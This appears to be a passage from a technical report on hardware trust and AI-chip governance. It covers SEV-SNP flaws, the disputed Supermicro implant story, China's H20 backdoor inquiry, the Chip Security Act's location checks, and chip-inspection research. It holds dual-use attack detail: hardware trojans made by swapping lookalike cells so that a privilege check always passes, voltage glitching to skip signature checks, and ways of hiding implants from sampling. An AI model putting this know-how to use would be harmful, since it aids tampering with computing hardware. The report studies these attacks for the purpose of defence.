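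Two further SEV-SNP flaws show why customers need to keep updating the minimum versions their verifiers accept. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, from January 2026, describes a low-severity flaw and includes the version values that customers should look for in attestation reports. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, from April, describes a flaw that could let a host administrator compromise the integrity of a protected virtual machine on some Zen 5 products. A verifier that still uses last year's minimum version may accept machines without these fixes.

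Customers who track flaws only by CVE number could miss the physical attacks. AMD's list of security notices, *Security is a Priority*, includes a notice on TEE.fail but gives no CVE for it. As of June 2026, the list showed no changes to that notice since AMD published it.

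## Suspected hidden functions in chips and boards

Most of the flaws described so far were mistakes in genuine products, but a buyer may also worry that somebody deliberately put an unwanted function into the hardware. Attestation can't rule this out, because it covers only what the device's own root of trust measures, which may not include an extra chip or circuit. Two disputes have involved this suspicion. The suspects in the first were Chinese operatives in the factories that built an American company's boards, and those in the second were an American chip designer and the US government.

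### Bloomberg's reports about Supermicro

Robertson and Riley (2018), in the Bloomberg Businessweek article *The Big Hack*, reported that operatives from a unit of China's army had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards during manufacturing. In 2015, when Amazon was considering buying the video-software company Elemental Technologies, testers supposedly found a chip about the size of a grain of rice in Elemental's servers that wasn't in the board's design. The attackers had disguised the chips as another kind of component, according to Meyer (2018), in *China’s Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*. One official told Bloomberg that the operation had reached almost 30 companies, including a major bank and Apple.

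A small chip on the wires between a BMC and its flash could change the firmware as the BMC reads it, and checking the flash's contents would not reveal the change.

Apple and Amazon said they had never found malicious chips in their servers. Supermicro said it had never found any either, and that no customer had reported one. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Their statements support the companies' denials, but neither agency said it had inspected any boards. In December 2018 Supermicro announced that an outside firm had tested samples of its boards and found no malicious hardware.

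In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, Schneier (2018) called the attack plausible but didn't believe it had happened. He argued that if somebody had put chips on boards in large numbers, a photograph of one would have appeared by then. He also pointed out easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor. Supermicro's faulty signature check is an example, since altered firmware needs no extra chip.

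Bloomberg stood by its story, and in February 2021 *The Long Hack* widened the allegations to include malicious code in the boards' start-up firmware and a long FBI investigation. It quoted Jay Tabb, a former head of the FBI's national security branch, as calling Supermicro "the perfect illustration" of the danger of manufacturing in China. But Tabb agreed to speak only in general terms and declined to discuss the investigation.

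No altered board was available for outsiders to examine when either article was published, and none is publicly known to have surfaced since. Almost 30 companies were supposedly affected, so many engineers would have handled the boards. The lack of even one after eight years is therefore strong evidence against an operation on that scale. It is weaker evidence against a few altered servers having been sent to chosen targets, because investigators could have seized them all.

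### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20. NVIDIA had designed this GPU for the Chinese market in late 2023 to comply with US export rules (德正, Deutsche Welle, 2025). The CAC told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors and submit supporting documents, according to the translation of its statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and said American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. The CAC published no test result and didn't describe a particular backdoor.

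China had some reason to ask whether NVIDIA's chips contained hidden functions. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer, had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track exported chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The US government's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features", which raised the question of which features already existed. But a proposal to require a function in future chips is poor evidence that NVIDIA had secretly built one into chips it had already sold.

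NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day and later published a longer denial, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The company had an obvious commercial reason to deny it, but it also had a strong reason not to build a backdoor, since it would lose customers far beyond China if one were discovered. The denial is credible but hard to verify because most GPU firmware is closed.

Under Chinese law a summons isn't normally a penalty, though it can lead to a formal security review. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in 2023, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove its products. In August 2025 Chinese authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* cites a Wall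 Street Journal report that China was requiring a security review of NVIDIA's processors.

The CAC doesn't appear to have published any technical finding. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China let in limited numbers of the more powerful H200 a year later. China also wants to build up its own chip industry, so neither the warning nor the later approval is much evidence of what is inside the chips.

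### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US bill behind the dispute, the Chip Security Act, is meant to stop smuggling. Members introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that prosecutors had indicted a Supermicro co-founder a week before the vote for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers.

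The March version of the Chip Security Act gives the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require a way of verifying whether exported chips have gone to forbidden destinations. The method needn't involve changing the chips. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks by ping. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but not surprise ones, so a smuggler would have time to hide the evidence.

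In a ping check, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a server in Singapore gets a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because the delay may come from the network. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away, but can make it seem nearer only by extracting its signing key and having an accomplice near Singapore answer for it.

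A location check of this kind can't stop the chip from working, so it isn't a kill switch. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft bill avoided language suggesting mandatory kill switches and also prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Foster's original idea of stopping unlicensed chips from starting was much closer to what China feared.

Supporters and the industry disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Foster says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing and NVIDIA didn't confirm his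 account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. A prototype shows that the measurement works, but not how many false alarms it would produce worldwide.

NVIDIA already offers fleet-monitoring software that can show where a customer's GPUs are, according to TechSpot. Customers choose whether to install it, and NVIDIA is publishing the source code of the part that runs on their machines. The software helps honest owners keep track of their equipment, but a smuggler would not install it.

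*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the combined package.

### Inspecting boards and their paperwork

An inspector can look for an added chip by comparing a board with its design or with a trusted sample. Cameras show the surface, and X-rays show the board's inner layers and the connections under its components. The comparison could reveal a chip the size of a grain of rice if the trusted sample has nothing in that place.

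The comparison fails if the reference board has the same implant, or if the attacker hides the new circuit inside the package of a legitimate component. Harmless differences also complicate the comparison, because manufacturers revise their boards and buy equivalent parts from several suppliers.

Inspectors also usually check only a sample. If a share *p* of the boards is altered and an inspector examines *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is

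1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If an attacker has altered one board in a thousand, examining 100 boards gives less than a 10% chance of finding an altered one, even if the inspector never makes a mistake. A 95% chance requires examining about 3,000 boards. If the attacker altered only the boards going to one customer, sampling other shipments wouldn't find any of them.

Provenance records show who made, shipped and received a part. Some manufacturers also sign a certificate that lists a server's components, so the buyer can check that the same ones arrive. These records make it harder to swap a part in transit. But they list only what the manufacturer believes it shipped, so they would omit an implant that a factory worker secretly added. An extra chip that never identifies itself wouldn't show up in an electronic inventory either. A component's certificate proves that the component holds a particular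 key, but doesn't rule out hidden functions.

### Comparing a chip with its design

Researchers can look for changes inside a chip by grinding and etching away the silicon from the back, photographing the circuits with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design files. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested this on four chips of different generations. One team created ten differences between each chip and its design file, and another team tried to find them. Each difference was an added or replaced cell, a small building block that performs a logical operation or stores a value.

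| Chip generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the newest chip. Becker, one of the researchers, told CASA, a research centre in Bochum, that better images and machine learning might catch those too.

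Later work suggests that better images won't be enough. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) compares cells by the positions of their vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots in the images. The similarity score is the number of matching vias divided by the number of distinct via positions, so two cells with 12 matches out of 16 positions score 0.75. On the 28 nm chip, five pairs of cells with different functions scored 1.

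Most of the lookalike gates have opposite functions. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes the 1 on unchanged. Swapping one for the other can reverse a decision without moving any wires. In the 28 nm layout of a small open-source processor, two such swaps made the check on privileged operations always pass, so any program could act as the operating system. The researchers simulated this design but didn't manufacture it.

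Their method found all 24 replaced cells in the 2023 test, including the three that the earlier team had missed, but it also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65 nm chip. They also found that designers can prevent such replacements at 28 nm by avoiding the nine lookalike cell types, which leaves an attacker no cell to swap for a lookalike with the opposite function. This increased the test chip's area by only 0.013%.

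Even so, a clean result wouldn't prove that a GPU has no hidden function. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can't use it on the one that goes into the server. Some changes to the silicon's chemical make-up also don't appear in ordinary microscope images. Imaging a whole GPU would be slow, too. The 28 nm test covered just under one square millimetre in 36 hours, and NVIDIA's H100 chip covers about 814. At that rate, one microscope would take about three and a half years, and the H100's much smaller features would need finer images. A government could afford many microscopes, but probably only enough to examine a few samples.

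Both studies also assume that the design files can be trusted. The method therefore suits Bloomberg's allegation that a factory departed from its customer's design. China suspected the designer, and a chip with a backdoor in its design would match the design files. To rule out such a backdoor, China's inspectors would need to understand the whole design, which is among NVIDIA's most valuable secrets.

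### Open verification hardware and remote control

One response is to make the part that must be trusted small and open. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor to AI chips that would monitor how developers use them and check that they follow agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A protective enclosure would reveal tampering. Outsiders could audit the processor's design for backdoors, much as they can with open roots of trust, and changes to the rules would need approval from parties chosen in advance. Two rival governments could then rely on the same device without either controlling it alone.

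Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add such hardware to their designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. New firmware for existing chips would be quicker, but auditors would struggle to confirm what it does on a closed chip. An attacker with physical access may also be able to make the chip skip a signature check by disturbing its voltage at the right moment.

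An open design doesn't show that the factory followed it, so somebody would still have to inspect samples. A small processor without lookalike cells should be much easier to inspect than a whole GPU.

NVIDIA objects to control functions in general. It argues that a built-in kill switch creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. The company cites the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a way for officials to read messages encrypted with it. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip.

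The argument is strongest against remote shutdown, because one stolen key or one mistake in the code could stop thousands of GPUs at once. It also applies to the part of Petrie and Aarne's proposal that covers promises about future use. They want the enclosure to be able to disable a chip permanently if it detects tampering, so an attacker who learned to set off the detector could destroy expensive hardware. Requiring several approvals protects against one stolen key but not against a flaw in the code that checks the approvals. A location reply carries less risk because it can't turn anything off, though it still adds code that handles outside messages.

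NVIDIA's argument doesn't account for the company's ability to sign new firmware for GPUs it has already sold, a form of control that buyers already accept. Even if today's chips have no kill switch, that doesn't guarantee that next year's update won't add one. A buyer who fears such an update can refuse to install it, but would then miss the fixes for known flaws.
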